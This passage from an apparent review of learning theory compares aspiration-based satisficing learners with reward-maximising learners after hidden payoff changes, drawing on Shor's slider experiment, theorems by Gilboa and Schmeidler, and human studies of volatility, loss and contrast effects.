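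A learner with an aspiration level can lose payoff through probability matching, which Rivas (2011) defines as choosing an action as often as it is the best choice. Suppose that in each period one of two actions pays 1 and the other pays 0, and that action A is the one that pays 1 with probability 0.7. A win-stay, lose-shift learner with an aspiration of 0.5 repeats its action after a 1 and switches after a 0, so it always chooses whichever action paid 1 in the last period, even if it had chosen the other one. It therefore picks A 70 percent of the time and succeeds in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of periods, while a learner that always picked A would succeed in 70 percent.

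A moving aspiration does not solve this, because an average of zeros and ones lies between 0 and 1, so every payoff of 0 still falls below the aspiration. In the working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin state that such departures from maximising persist in a large class of decision problems.

Their results concern long-run performance in a problem that stays the same, and a hidden change partly reverses the conclusion. If the two probabilities swap without notice, the win-stay, lose-shift learner picks B 70 percent of the time from the second period after the swap onwards, and so succeeds in 58 percent of periods, as it did before. Switching after every failure limited its success rate in the stable problem, but it also lets the learner recover immediately.

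*Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* suggests that a higher aspiration does not always produce more search in learners that remember how often each action succeeded. In its example, the better action's payoff is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and the worse action's anywhere between 0 and 1. With a high aspiration of 1, the better action succeeds half the time and the worse one never does. With a moderate aspiration of 0.75, the success rates are 75 and 25 percent. After one try of each action, the worse one looks better in about 6 percent of cases under the moderate aspiration and in none under the high one. The high aspiration gives clearer feedback, so the learner becomes confident sooner and explores less.

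The paper also tested this on people, who were randomly assigned a high or a moderate aspiration and then chose repeatedly among uncertain research investments. Those with the high aspiration stuck with the best option more and explored more narrowly. After a disruptive change in the payoffs, they adapted later and their performance took longer to recover. So the usual link between high aspirations and search depends on the learner responding directly to each disappointment. If the learner stores successes and failures in a long record, a high aspiration can make it adapt more slowly.

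### What the theorems assume

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, proved that a learner with the right kind of aspiration will in the end choose the best action almost all the time. Their learner remembers every payoff and picks the action with the highest score:

score = number of tries × (average payoff − aspiration)

If every action's average payoff is below the aspiration level, each try makes that action's score more negative, so the learner turns to actions it has tried less. If only one action's average payoff is above the aspiration level, the learner keeps choosing that action.

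The aspiration has to be "realistic" and "ambitious". It is realistic if it moves gradually towards the best average payoff so far. It is ambitious if it starts high, or if the learner keeps raising it above the best average, less and less often but without ever stopping.

Starting with a high aspiration level leads the learner to the best action with high probability, but how high the level must be depends on payoffs the learner doesn't know. Raising the level repeatedly works with probability 1 from any starting level. The learner must also adjust its level to the payoffs it receives, because if it starts high and never adjusts, it will try all actions about equally often. A learner that adjusts this way but neither starts high nor raises its level may stay with an inferior action forever.

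The theorem assumes that each action always draws its payoffs from the same distribution, with a finite mean and variance. A hidden change breaks this assumption, and two features that are harmless in a stable problem then make the learner slow to respond. One is that the gap between lifts grows. If the learner lifts its aspiration in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the gap is about 200 periods by period 10,000 and about 2,000 by period 1,000,000. Lifting the aspiration at a constant rate would avoid this, but the learner would then keep choosing inferior actions for some fixed share of the time, which the theorem rules out.

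The other feature is the long memory. Suppose the learner has received 1,000 payoffs of 60 from A and 100 payoffs of 40 from B when B's payoff rises to 80. The learner then raises its aspiration from 60 to 65, and the gap above 60 shrinks by 10 percent in each later period. This increase makes the learner try B nine times before it returns to A. B's average reaches 60 only after 100 new payoffs, so the learner settles on B only after several more increases in its aspiration.

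Gilboa and Schmeidler thought satisficing made most sense in novel situations, where knowledge goes out of date before anyone can use it. They chose the stable setting to show that satisficing need not be naive when the same problem recurs. They also expected a similar result when actions resemble one another, such as prices of $20 and $20.01. But Guerdjikova (2008), in *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*, showed that under their aspiration rule the result generally fails when actions are similar.

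In *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata*, Chasparis (2018) studied several learners playing coordination games. In his example, two players get 5 each if both choose A and 4 each if both choose B, but a player who chooses A alone gets only 1. B is therefore the safer choice, and simpler reinforcement learners may end up choosing it. In his rule, every payoff strengthens the action that brought it, but a payoff below the learner's running average strengthens it less. The players also occasionally choose at random. Chasparis proved that as these random choices become very rare, the players spend almost all their time at the outcome that pays 5. This result again requires fixed payoffs. If a hidden change made B the better outcome, players who hardly ever chose at random could take a very long time to move there.

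*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) gives a stronger guarantee for a single learner with a fixed aspiration. The learner uses the same score as Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Each action gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. If at least one action's probability exceeds the aspiration, the learner eventually chooses only such actions. If the aspiration is midway between the best and second-best probabilities, total regret stays below a finite limit however long the learner continues. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge that their proof of this second result uses approximations, and they use simulations to support the result.

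Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's learner avoids the usual log T growth in regret because its aspiration already contains information about the two best actions. A hidden change can make that information wrong. In the running example, the correct aspiration is initially 50, midway between the payoffs of 60 and 40. The four changes move the midpoint to 35, 90, 70 and 0 respectively, and 50 no longer lies between the two payoffs in any case.

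In the simulation by Garivier and Moulines, the two best actions at first succeeded with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so the correct aspiration was 0.45. By period 3,000, a learner with this aspiration would have settled on the better action. The other action then succeeded with probability 0.9 for 2,000 periods, but the learner would almost certainly ignore it and miss about 800 successes.

This learner can also be slow to notice a loss. If it has received 60 from A 1,000 times and its aspiration is 50, A's score is 10,000. After A falls to 30, each choice of A lowers that score by only 20, so the learner stays with A for about 500 periods and earns about 5,000 less than it would have from B, which gives 40. After that, it still chooses A about once every three periods, because B's payoff is also below 50 and returning to A at that rate keeps the two scores about equal.

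## Which learner matched people in a laboratory test?

Shor compared ten learning models with people's choices, and satisficing with trembles fit best overall. Its lead over most of the others came mainly from the minutes before the hidden change in payoffs. In the minutes after the change, five models fit better than it did in one of his two treatments, and four of those five had no aspiration level.

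### One slider, ten minutes and one hidden change

Shor took his data from a larger experiment that he ran with Eric Friedman, Scott Shenker and Barry Sopher. Each subject played a monopolist and used an on-screen slider to set a quantity from 0 to 100. A new payoff appeared every second for ten minutes, or 600 periods, and the screen also showed earlier payoffs. A subject who left the slider alone repeated the same quantity.

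The subjects did not know the payoff function, how high or low payoffs could go, or what a reasonable payoff would be. They knew that the payoff function might change, but not when or why, so they were probably more alert to a change than most people are in daily life. Payoffs had no noise, so a quantity always gave the same payoff until the payoff function changed, which it did once.

Both treatments began with

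payoff = 3q − (3/80)q²

where q is the quantity. The best choice was 40, with a payoff of 60. In Treatment 1, which had 56 subjects, the payoff function changed after seven minutes to (10/3)q − (1/36)q². In Treatment 2, which had 22 subjects, it changed after five minutes to (8/3)q − (1/45)q², but only for quantities of 45 or more. The table gives rounded payoffs for some quantities.

| Quantity | Before the change | Treatment 1, after | Treatment 2, after |
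|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 56 | 45 |
| 40 | 60 | 89 | 60 |
| 50 | 56 | 97 | 78 |
| 60 | 45 | 100 | 80 |
| 80 | 0 | 89 | 71 |
| 100 | −75 | 56 | 44 |

The best quantity moved from 40 to 60 in both treatments, but the change looked different to a subject who had settled on 40. In Treatment 1, this subject's payoff rose from 60 to 89, and choosing a quantity of 60 would add another 11. This is like the case in the running example where both actions improve and B improves more. In Treatment 2, the subject's payoff stayed at 60 while a better choice paid 80, as when B alone improves. The subject could discover this change only by trying a quantity of 45 or more, but one try was usually enough because every quantity from 45 to 89 now paid more than 60.

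### How people adapted

In Treatment 1, the median choice reached the new best quantity within 100 seconds. In Treatment 2, it followed a similar path after a slightly longer delay.

Subjects kept exploring in bursts long after they had found the best quantity. A subject would stay at the best quantity, run through the quantities below it and then those above it (or the other way round), and settle again. The experimenters called these bursts "arrhythmic heartbeat patterns" because of their shape when plotted against time. A learner that explores at random with the same small probability in every period would instead scatter its tries over time. Bursts work well in Treatment 2 because a sweep of the whole range includes the quantities that have improved.

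In informal interviews afterwards, subjects said they had worked out what a good payoff was and then tried to keep their payoffs in that range. Many said they were content with their payoff but occasionally wanted to see whether they could do better. When their idea of a good payoff changed, they assumed the environment had changed and started learning again, largely ignoring earlier payoffs.

Their choices give some support to the last of these reports. Shor compared the average choice in the first three minutes of each treatment with the average choice in the three minutes after each change. The path from 40 up to 60 nearly mirrored the path subjects had first taken down to 40, and he found no sign that old habits slowed the move up. However, averages can hide a few people who never moved.

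### How Shor measured fit

Each model gives a probability for every quantity in every period, and Shor compared these probabilities with what the subject did. His measure is the mean squared deviation. For one period it is

(1 − probability of the quantity the subject chose)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all other quantities

Lower scores are better. He reduced the 101 quantities to ten, from 10 to 100, to make the simulations manageable, and rounded each subject's choices up. A model that gives every quantity a probability of 0.1 scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.900 whatever the subject chooses. A model that gives 0.7 to one quantity and divides the rest equally scores 0.10 if the subject chooses that quantity and 1.43 if not. A confident model can therefore score worse than random choice when it is wrong.

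A benchmark that always predicts the best quantity gets a score equal to twice the share of periods in which it is wrong. It scored 0.938 before the change in Treatment 1, so subjects were at the best of the ten quantities about 53 percent of the time. In Treatment 2 it scored 1.441, so subjects were at the best quantity only 28 percent of the time. Rounding explains part of the shortfall, because a quantity of 41 pays just 0.04 less than 40 but counts as 50.

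Shor fitted each model to Treatment 1, using one set of parameters for all 56 subjects. He then used those parameters unchanged to predict Treatment 2. In the table, "full" Roth-Erev includes forgetting and random exploration, and both aspiration models have moving aspirations with trembles.

| Model | Treatment 1, overall | Treatment 1, before | Treatment 1, after | Treatment 2, before | Treatment 2, after |
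|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | 0.757 | 0.705 | 0.879 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Evolving aspirations | 0.795 | 0.776 | 0.838 | 0.828 | 0.829 |
| Roth-Erev, moving reference point | 0.794 | 0.725 | 0.955 | 0.805 | 1.024 |
| Roth-Erev, fixed reference point | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.976 | 0.804 | 0.996 |
| Responsive learning automaton | 0.824 | 0.802 | 0.876 | 0.861 | 0.899 |
| Roth-Erev with resetting | 0.834 | 0.822 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.865 |
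| Full Roth-Erev | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.859 | 0.851 | 0.871 |
| Roth-Erev with random exploration | 0.838 | 0.818 | 0.883 | 0.846 | 0.911 |
| Roth-Erev with forgetting | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.904 |
| Basic Roth-Erev | 0.852 | 0.829 | 0.906 | 0.841 | 0.918 |
| Random choice | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Satisficing has the lowest (best) overall score in Treatment 1 and the lowest score after the change in Treatment 2. When Shor fitted the models to each subject separately, it beat each of the eight models without aspirations for at least three quarters of the subjects. It also matched the spread of people's choices, which was wide at first, narrowed around 40, widened after the change, and then narrowed around 60. However, its overall score is only 16 percent better than that of random choice.

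### What changes when the minutes after the change count separately

The overall score gives 70 percent of its weight to the seven minutes before the change in Treatment 1, when satisficing was clearly ahead. Lower scores are better, and after the change satisficing scored 0.879, only slightly better than random choice and behind both evolving aspirations (0.838) and full Roth-Erev (0.859). With equal weights, satisficing would still have led evolving aspirations, by 0.792 to 0.807. It would have lost that lead if the part after the change had received more than about 63 percent of the weight.

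Shor chose the parameters to fit the whole ten minutes, so these later scores do not show the best each model can do after a change. A satisficing model with more frequent trembles might have responded better to the change but fit the earlier minutes less well.

Reference points did the most harm after the change when he added them to the Roth-Erev model. With a fixed reference point, the model's score after the change rose from 0.906 to 0.976, which is worse than random choice (lower is better). Its score before the change fell from 0.829 to 0.759, so its overall score still improved by 0.028. That was twice the improvement from random exploration, and he counts it as evidence that people use reference points.

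Before the change, a quantity of 40 paid 60, and quantities of 30 and 50 both paid 56.25. In the basic model, the chance of an action depends on its share of the total score, and 60 is only 7 percent more than 56.25. If the model first subtracts a reference point of 50, the payoffs become 10 and 6.25, and 10 is 60 percent more than 6.25, so the model settles on 40 much faster. When 40 starts to pay 89 in Treatment 1, the same subtraction leaves 39, so the old choice gains strength almost four times as quickly as before. Shor writes that such a model rates the old action "even better than before".

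A reward-maximising learner that always picks the option with the highest estimated payoff would also settle firmly on 40, without any reference point. So the better fit before the change may only mean that people distinguish sharply between 60 and 56, which the basic Roth-Erev model cannot do.

Forgetting had the opposite effect, making the basic model slightly worse before the change (from 0.829 to 0.840) and considerably better afterwards (from 0.906 to 0.871). These effects nearly cancel in the overall score, which improved by about 0.3 percent, and Shor concludes that forgetting explains little. But the score after the change matters more for a question about hidden changes.

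### Memory without an aspiration level

The responsive learning automaton has a short memory but no aspiration level, which makes it the most useful model for separating the two. Eric Friedman and Scott Shenker designed it, and Chen and Khoroshilov (2003) list it among the learning models that depend only on a player's own actions and payoffs. It suits network contexts, the term Greenwald, Friedman and Shenker use in *Learning in Network Contexts* for settings where users see only the outcome of their own play and update at very different rates.

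The automaton stores only its current probabilities. After each payoff, it moves the same fraction of every other action's probability to the action it just used. That fraction is the payoff multiplied by a learning speed, which Shor estimated at 0.0005. A payoff of 60 therefore moves 3 percent of the other actions' probability, so an action with a probability of 10 percent rises to 12.7 percent. A payoff of 100 moves 5 percent. No action may fall below a small minimum probability, so the automaton always explores a little at random.

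The automaton had a slightly better overall score (0.824) than the Roth-Erev model with random exploration (0.838), which has the same number of parameters and a long memory. The difference was much larger when Shor fitted each subject separately. The Roth-Erev model then scored 0.725, the automaton 0.615 and satisficing 0.554. So the automaton, which has no aspiration level, scored almost two thirds of the way from the Roth-Erev model to satisficing. Forgetting also looks more important in these fits. Adding it improved the basic Roth-Erev model's score from 0.817 to 0.676, while adding a fixed reference point improved it to 0.693.

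The pooled fits may show so little benefit from forgetting because people forget at such different speeds that a single rate is of little use. Fitting each subject separately also favours flexible models, since three parameters for each of 56 subjects make 168 in total. Small differences in score mean little. The Roth-Erev model with a moving reference point includes the fixed version as a special case, so its best fit cannot be worse. Yet it scored slightly worse, at 0.695 against 0.693, so the search must have missed better parameter values.

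In Treatment 2, the automaton was the slowest of the models that responded at all. It first settled on 50, next to the old best quantity, and only began to move towards 60 near the end. It tried quantities close to the old best first because they still had most of the remaining probability, and 50 gave a payoff of 78, against 80 for the best quantity. People searching the whole range would have avoided settling on 50.

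Unlike the automaton, satisficing has an aspiration level and trembles that also produce bursts of exploration. Shor did not test a model with a short memory and bursts of exploration but no aspiration level, so we can't tell from his results how much of satisficing's remaining advantage comes from each feature.

### Why did people respond faster when their payoff rose?

Subjects responded sooner in Treatment 1, where their payoff jumped to 89, than in Treatment 2, where it stayed at 60. Satisficing predicts the opposite, because a settled learner can switch only after a tremble lifts its aspiration above its payoff, which is 89 in Treatment 1 but only 60 in Treatment 2.

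The median tremble probability in Shor's separate fits was 0.025 per period. If each tremble is equally likely to move the aspiration to any level between 0 and 100, 11 percent of trembles in Treatment 1 would put it above 89, and a tremble would disturb a settled learner about once in 360 periods. In Treatment 2, 40 percent would put it above 60, so this would happen about once in 100 periods. The range of 0 to 100 is an assumption, though it matches the payoffs available in Treatment 1 after the change.

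Only 180 periods were left after the change in Treatment 1. The chance of at least one disturbing tremble in that time is 39 percent. It is 24 percent in the first 100 periods, and the median choice had reached the new best quantity by then. In Treatment 2, the chance over the remaining 300 periods is 95 percent. If trembles in Treatment 2 went only up to 80, the highest payoff available, the wait for a disturbing one would be 160 periods, still much shorter than in Treatment 1.

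Shor's simulated satisficers nevertheless moved to the new best quantity in Treatment 1. The tremble probability in the pooled fit, which he does not report, may be higher than 0.025, and some of the simulated learners may not have settled on 40 before the change. But the scores fit the calculation, since satisficing did hardly better than random choice after the visible rise in Treatment 1 and better than every other model after the invisible change in Treatment 2.

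Another result casts doubt on trembles as the explanation for Treatment 1. Shor split its subjects into two groups at the median tremble probability. The estimated probabilities were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 0.055, so the upper half should have had disturbing trembles about three times as often as the lower half. But both groups responded to the change about equally well. They differed mainly in the stable part, where subjects with fewer trembles stayed closer to the best quantity.

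A simpler explanation is that the jump from 60 to 89 surprised people, and that they reacted as a learner with an alarm for changes does. Their reference point would then have been the payoff they expected from the quantity they had chosen, not an aspiration level. In Treatment 2 nothing surprising happened until a subject explored, which is also how Shor explains the delay. An aspiration could produce the same behaviour if the sudden gain made people hope for more than 89, but in the models Shor tested, aspirations only drift towards recent payoffs or jump at random.

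The difference in speed was small, and the two groups differed in other ways. The change came at different times, for instance, and subjects in Treatment 2 had been further from the best quantity before it. But moving to the new best quantity was worth 20 per period in Treatment 2 and 11 in Treatment 1, so the incentives should have made subjects in Treatment 2 faster.

### A model that starts again after a surprise

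Shor built a model around this idea, which he calls "two-stage world resetting". It chooses actions as the basic Roth-Erev model does, but also stores an expected payoff for each action. Once these expectations have been accurate for several periods, it marks the environment as learned. If payoffs then differ from the expected ones in five periods, it resets all scores to their starting value and starts learning again. Because payoffs had no noise, any threshold from 1 to 30 periods gave very similar results.

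Resetting improved the basic model's score after the change in Treatment 1 from 0.906 to 0.861, more than either forgetting or random exploration did alone. It also helped slightly before the change, when there was nothing to reset. Without resetting, the basic model can still respond to a late change only if its starting scores are very high, which keeps it choosing almost at random for longer. The best starting score was 300 for the basic model and 125 for the version that resets.

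Even an action score of 125 makes learning slow. With ten actions at that score, a payoff of 60 raises an action's probability only from 10 to about 14 percent. The resetting model therefore starts again at the right moment but takes a long time to find the new best quantity. Its score of 0.865 after the change in Treatment 2, against 0.818 for satisficing, may reflect this slow learning more than any flaw in resetting itself. A fairer test would add the same reset to a learner that settles faster.

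The evidence for the model is also weaker because Shor designed it after seeing the data and talking to the subjects. He acknowledges this and does not treat the model as a fair competitor. In a noisy setting, it would also need further parameters to set how large a surprise must be before it counts. The interviews also guided his choice of the other models, including the aspiration models, so his prediction of Treatment 2 tests the parameters from Treatment 1 but is not an independent test of his choice of models.

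### How far the results extend

The experiment never lowered a settled subject's payoff, so it did not test the situation in which an aspiration level helps most. Each subject also experienced only one change, so the experiment cannot show whether people begin to expect changes after seeing several.

The lack of noise also made surprise and disappointment easy to recognise. Shor notes that real decision makers, unlike his subjects, have to deal with noise and subtler changes.

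Cutting the choices from 101 quantities to ten also helped the models. In simulations with all 101, none of the models followed the data well within 600 periods, because each treats neighbouring quantities, such as 40 and 41, as unrelated actions. People learn from one quantity what nearby quantities are likely to pay. A model that did the same might change the ranking.

The ten models also leave out an important rival, a reward-maximising learner with a constant step size that favours its highest estimate. Roth-Erev with forgetting comes closest, but it distinguishes poorly between 60 and 56. Economists had other candidates by then. Chen and Khoroshilov list one, Sarin and Vahid's 1999 model of payoff-assessment learning, among the rules that need only a player's own payoffs. The poor results of the Roth-Erev models are therefore not evidence against reward-maximising learners in general.

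Shor gives no margins of error for the fit scores, and Treatment 2 had only 22 subjects. He posted the paper in an online archive in January 2003, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal. EconPapers' list of his publications, *Details about Mikhael Shor*, includes it only among the working papers.

### When other people's choices change the payoffs

Friedman, Shor and colleagues published the larger experiment in a journal as *An experiment on learning with limited information* (2004). Subjects shared a market or a facility, so each person's payoff function shifted whenever someone else changed their choice. In one game they acted as competing firms that each choose a quantity. Game theory predicts that such firms will end at the Nash equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its own quantity alone. Friedman and colleagues found little evidence that subjects reached it.

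When some players could update less often than others, play moved towards an outcome that favoured the slower player. A textbook example with two firms shows how this can happen. Each firm earns its quantity multiplied by (12 minus the total quantity). At the Nash equilibrium, both choose 4 and earn 16. If the slow firm tries 6, the fast firm soon adjusts to 3, its best reply, and the slow firm then earns 18. If the fast firm tries 6 while the slow firm is still at 4, it earns only 12 and goes back to 4. Each firm learns correctly from its own payoffs, but the slow firm's payoffs include the other firm's response. A fast response could only help in Shor's one-person task, but here it lets the slower player take the larger share.

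Subjects converged more reliably in a serial cost sharing game, which divides the cost of a shared facility so that light users do not pay for the demands of heavy ones. This advantage tended to shrink as the number of players grew, which Friedman and colleagues attribute to frequent, structured exploration that spread from player to player. *Asynchronous Learning with Limited Information*, the working-paper version (Sopher, Friedman and colleagues, 2000), adds that even when play converged, it could take too long to matter in practice.

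People who search after a surprise would produce such cascades. One player's burst of exploration changes the others' payoffs, they take this as a sign that the environment has changed, and their own searches disturb everyone again. Satisficing players would also produce a cascade whenever someone's exploration pushed the others' payoffs below their aspirations. The cascades are evidence against a long memory, because players who averaged payoffs over hundreds of periods would hardly react to a brief disturbance. However, they do not show whether surprise or disappointment triggers the search.

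## Where else do people depart from both kinds of learner?

People change how fast they learn, judge an option partly by the alternatives it was presented with, and repeat actions partly because they have taken them before. Neither a reward-maximising learner with a fixed step size nor a learner with a single aspiration level does any of this. Most of the evidence comes from noisier tasks than Shor's.

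### Learning faster when the world is changeable

No fixed step size works well both when payoffs are stable and when they change. Suppose the chance of a reward drops from 80 to 20 percent. On average, an estimate with a step size of 0.1 takes 7 observations to fall below 50 percent, while one with a step size of 0.3 takes 2. But when nothing changes, the faster estimate is only as reliable as an average of 6 payoffs, while the slower one is as reliable as an average of 19.

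*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people adjust their step size. Eighteen subjects chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, exactly one of which was correct each time. In the stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 percent of the time. In the volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80 percent blue and 80 percent green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the subjects had the volatile phase first. The screen showed the reward for each colour if correct, so subjects had to learn only the odds. They did not need to explore, because every outcome showed the result for both colours.

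Subjects used a larger step size in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. A win-stay, lose-shift learner would have reacted to every failure in the same way throughout. The subjects' step sizes were close to those of an ideal learner that works out from the outcomes how changeable the odds are. This learner predicted 87 percent of their choices, although Behrens and colleagues did not fit its learning to the subjects. A learner with one fitted step size per subject predicted 85 percent, and one with a separate step size for each phase predicted 86 percent. Subjects did adjust their step sizes, but a learner with a fixed step size predicts their choices nearly as well.

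A surprising payoff can also be noise, in which case a learner should use a smaller step size. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, varied noise and real change separately. Seventy people completed six blocks of 60 trials, choosing between two shapes that differed in how much they won and lost. They learned faster when the underlying amounts changed more, as they should. But they did not consistently learn more slowly when the amounts were noisier, and in blocks with little real change, noise made them learn faster. An ideal learner reproduced this pattern once Pulcu and Browning restricted it to coarse estimates of noise and change, so people seem to mistake some noise for change.

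In the preprint *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) found better average results in a much larger sample of 2,532 online participants. Participants moved a bucket to catch coins that a hidden bird dropped. On average, they learned faster when the bird moved more, and slower when the wind scattered the coins more. The cover story described both the bird and the wind, which may have made the two easier to separate.

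The averages hide large differences between people. By Fang and Piray's criteria, 526 participants clearly made both adjustments. Another 349 treated noise as change and learned faster when the wind was strong, while 315 treated change as noise and learned more slowly when the bird moved more. The rest fell into none of these groups. Those who mistook noise for change scored higher on anxiety and depression than those who mistook change for noise, but lower on gambling and related problems. These differences were statistically significant but not large.

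Learning is not always faster in volatile conditions either. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents and adults had smaller step sizes in the volatile version of a foraging task. They chose more randomly instead, which earned them more. *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* reports average step sizes of 0.22 for bats with stable feeders and 0.14 for those with volatile feeders, with wide variation between animals. A bat learns only about the feeder it visits, so learning faster from each visit may help it less than visiting other feeders.

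### Improvements are harder to notice than declines

People are slower to move to an option that has improved than to leave one that has become worse, even when they can see the payoffs of both. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022), online participants made 100 choices between a safe option that always paid 250 points and a risky one that paid either 500 or 0. The chance of 500 rose by one percentage point per trial, from 1 to 100 percent, in one condition and fell from 100 percent at the same rate in another. The two options were equally good at trial 50, after which the better option became the worse one.

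Some participants saw only the payoff of the option they chose, and others saw both payoffs. The table shows how often they chose the better option in the second half.

| What participants saw | Risky option improved | Risky option declined |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of their own choice | 44% | 67% |
| Payoffs of both options | 52% | 64% |

When participants see only the payoff of the option they chose, the hot-stove effect can explain the difference. After a few early zeros, they avoid the risky option and so never find out that it has improved. A reward-maximising learner without exploration would do the same. When participants see both payoffs, however, they can find out without choosing the risky option. A learner with a step size of 0.1 that updates both estimates after every trial would then lag about 9 trials behind the true odds, whether they were rising or falling, and switch at around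 trial 60. In the improving condition, participants chose the risky option more than half the time only after trial 75.

A satisficing learner gets the direction right. With an aspiration of 250, it never leaves the safe option, and it leaves a declining risky option after a payoff of 0. However, many participants switched to the improved option, which this learner would never do.

A dislike of risk may explain part of the difference. In a third condition, the chance of 500 stayed at 50 percent, so the options were equally good on average, yet participants took the risky one only 38 to 44 percent of the time. Someone who wants a 60 percent chance before taking the risk will switch 10 trials late when the risky option improves and 10 trials early when it declines, even if they track the odds accurately.

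To see who adapted successfully, Konstantinidis and colleagues also divided participants by how often they chose the better option in the last 30 trials, and fitted three learning models to everyone's choices. In all three models, the successful participants relied more on recent payoffs than the others did, regardless of which way the odds had changed. A second data set gave the same result. The finding is partly circular, because fitting a model to the choices of someone who switched late will almost inevitably give older payoffs more weight.

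With both payoffs visible, the median fitted step size was 0.12 when the risky option declined, 0.06 when it improved and 0.02 when nothing changed. Participants were assigned to these conditions at random, so the differences must come from the task. A single fixed step size therefore cannot describe how similar people learn in all three conditions.

### Values that depend on the alternatives

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* that people judge a payoff of 10 cents differently depending on where it occurs, whereas both simple learners would judge it the same way everywhere. Their 60 subjects learned about symbols that always appeared in the same pairs. One pair offered gains of €1, another offered gains of 10 cents, and two more threatened losses of the same sizes. In each pair, one symbol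 gave the better outcome 75 percent of the time and the other gave it 25 percent of the time.

Subjects learned somewhat better when €1 was at stake than when 10 cents was, and about equally well from gains and losses. Bavard and colleagues then paired the symbols in every possible combination and asked subjects to choose the more valuable one, without feedback. Subjects chose the better symbol of the 10-cent pair, worth 7.5 cents per choice, in 71 percent of the comparisons in which it appeared, but chose the worse symbol of the €1 pair in only 41 percent, although it was worth 25 cents. On average they also preferred a symbol that lost 10 cents a quarter of the time to one that gained 10 cents a quarter of the time.

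A reward-maximising learner with accurate estimates would make neither mistake. A learner with one aspiration level could make the first if it counted any gain as a success and compared success rates of 75 and 25 percent. It could not make the second, because no single threshold makes an occasional loss more satisfactory than an occasional gain. To make both mistakes, a learner needs a separate reference point for each pair. The model that fitted best overall combined the actual payoff with a payoff rescaled to its pair, so people kept some information about absolute amounts.

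The payoffs in this experiment never changed, but the running example shows how such values might work after a hidden change. Suppose a learner sees the payoffs of both A and B and values each by its distance from their average. When both payoffs fall by 50, A is still 10 above the average and B 10 below it, so this learner has no reason to leave A, whereas both earlier learners left it. But valuing options this way can later lead it to choose the smaller payoff. If it has also found that C pays 20 and D pays 10, it values C above its pair's average and B below its own. Offered a choice between B at its original 40 and C at 20, it would choose C.

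### Losses and the search for improvement

When every option brings a loss, a satisficing learner with an aspiration of zero keeps switching. Pang, Blanco and colleagues (2016) found in *To not settle for small losses* that people instead move towards an option that makes their payoffs rise, even when it leaves them worse off.

Pang and colleagues' subjects chose repeatedly between two decks of cards. In the first experiment, one deck always gave 40 points more immediately. Each choice of the other, "increasing" deck added 5 points to each of the next ten payoffs, so choosing it meant giving up 40 points to gain 50. In the second experiment, it meant giving up 60 points to gain 50, a net loss. Each experiment had a gains condition and a losses condition, which differed only in that the researchers subtracted 10 points from every payoff in the losses condition.

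| Experiment and condition | Payoff from always taking the increasing deck | Payoff from always taking the other deck | Share of choices from the increasing deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, gains | 15 | 5 | 28% |
| First, losses | 5 | −5 | 50% |
| Second, gains | −5 | 5 | 10% |
| Second, losses | −15 | −5 | 33% |

Subtracting 10 points from every payoff does not change which deck is better, so a reward-maximising learner whose estimates have settled should choose the same way in both conditions. In both experiments, people chose the increasing deck far more often when the other deck would end in a loss. As a result, people in the second experiment earned an average of 488 points in that condition, after adding back the 10 points per trial, against 1,088 in the gains condition.

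Losses did not simply make people switch more often. In the first experiment, people switched on about 22 percent of trials in both conditions. In the second, they switched more often in the losses condition, but only because people in the gains condition hardly left the better deck.

Pang and colleagues conclude that people facing losses pay more attention to whether payoffs are getting better or worse than expected. They support this with a learning model that counts pleasant and unpleasant surprises. However, in the published formula, the weight that was higher in the losses condition multiplies the expected payoff rather than the count of surprises, so people's choices are stronger evidence for the conclusion than the model is.

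Searching for improvement makes sense if payoffs respond to one's own choices, as they did here. It makes less sense in the contribution games of Nax and colleagues, because the other players' coins add the same amount to a player's payoff whatever that player contributes. The best contribution is therefore the same whatever the others contribute, just as the best choice stays the same in the running example when both payoffs fall by 50, so a fall in payoff is no reason to search. Yet players changed their contribution more often, and by more, after a fall in payoff than after a rise. They also tended to continue in a direction that had just raised their payoff. The same tendencies appeared in versions where players knew the rules.

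### Persistence after success

Success can make people slower to abandon a strategy that has stopped working. In *The Paradox of Success* (2000), Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith studied American airlines and trucking companies before and after deregulation. The companies that had done best beforehand changed their strategies least afterwards, which hurt their performance. In a laboratory study, the more successful participants also persisted more after a radical change. They were more satisfied with their results, more confident in their strategy and less inclined to seek information from critics.

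A reward-maximising learner would behave similarly. In the running example, it would take 19 periods instead of 11 to leave A if A had paid 100 before falling to 30, because its estimate would have further to fall. But an aspiration learner should leave sooner after greater past success, because a payoff of 30 is more disappointing to a learner used to 100 than to one used to 60.

The laboratory participants directly contradict this prediction, because the successful ones also set themselves higher goals yet persisted more. Similarly, in the experiment on research investments described earlier, people with high aspirations adapted later to a disruptive change. But slow estimates cannot fully explain the companies' behaviour, because deregulation was public knowledge and their managers did not have to discover it from their payoffs.

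### Disappointment with a smaller reward

Animals sometimes reject a reward that they would accept if they had not expected a better one. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him hide banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. The monkeys often searched around the cup and left the lettuce untouched, although they would eat lettuce if they had seen it hidden. Psychologists call this a negative contrast effect, in which an animal responds less to a reduced reward than it would if the reward had always been small.

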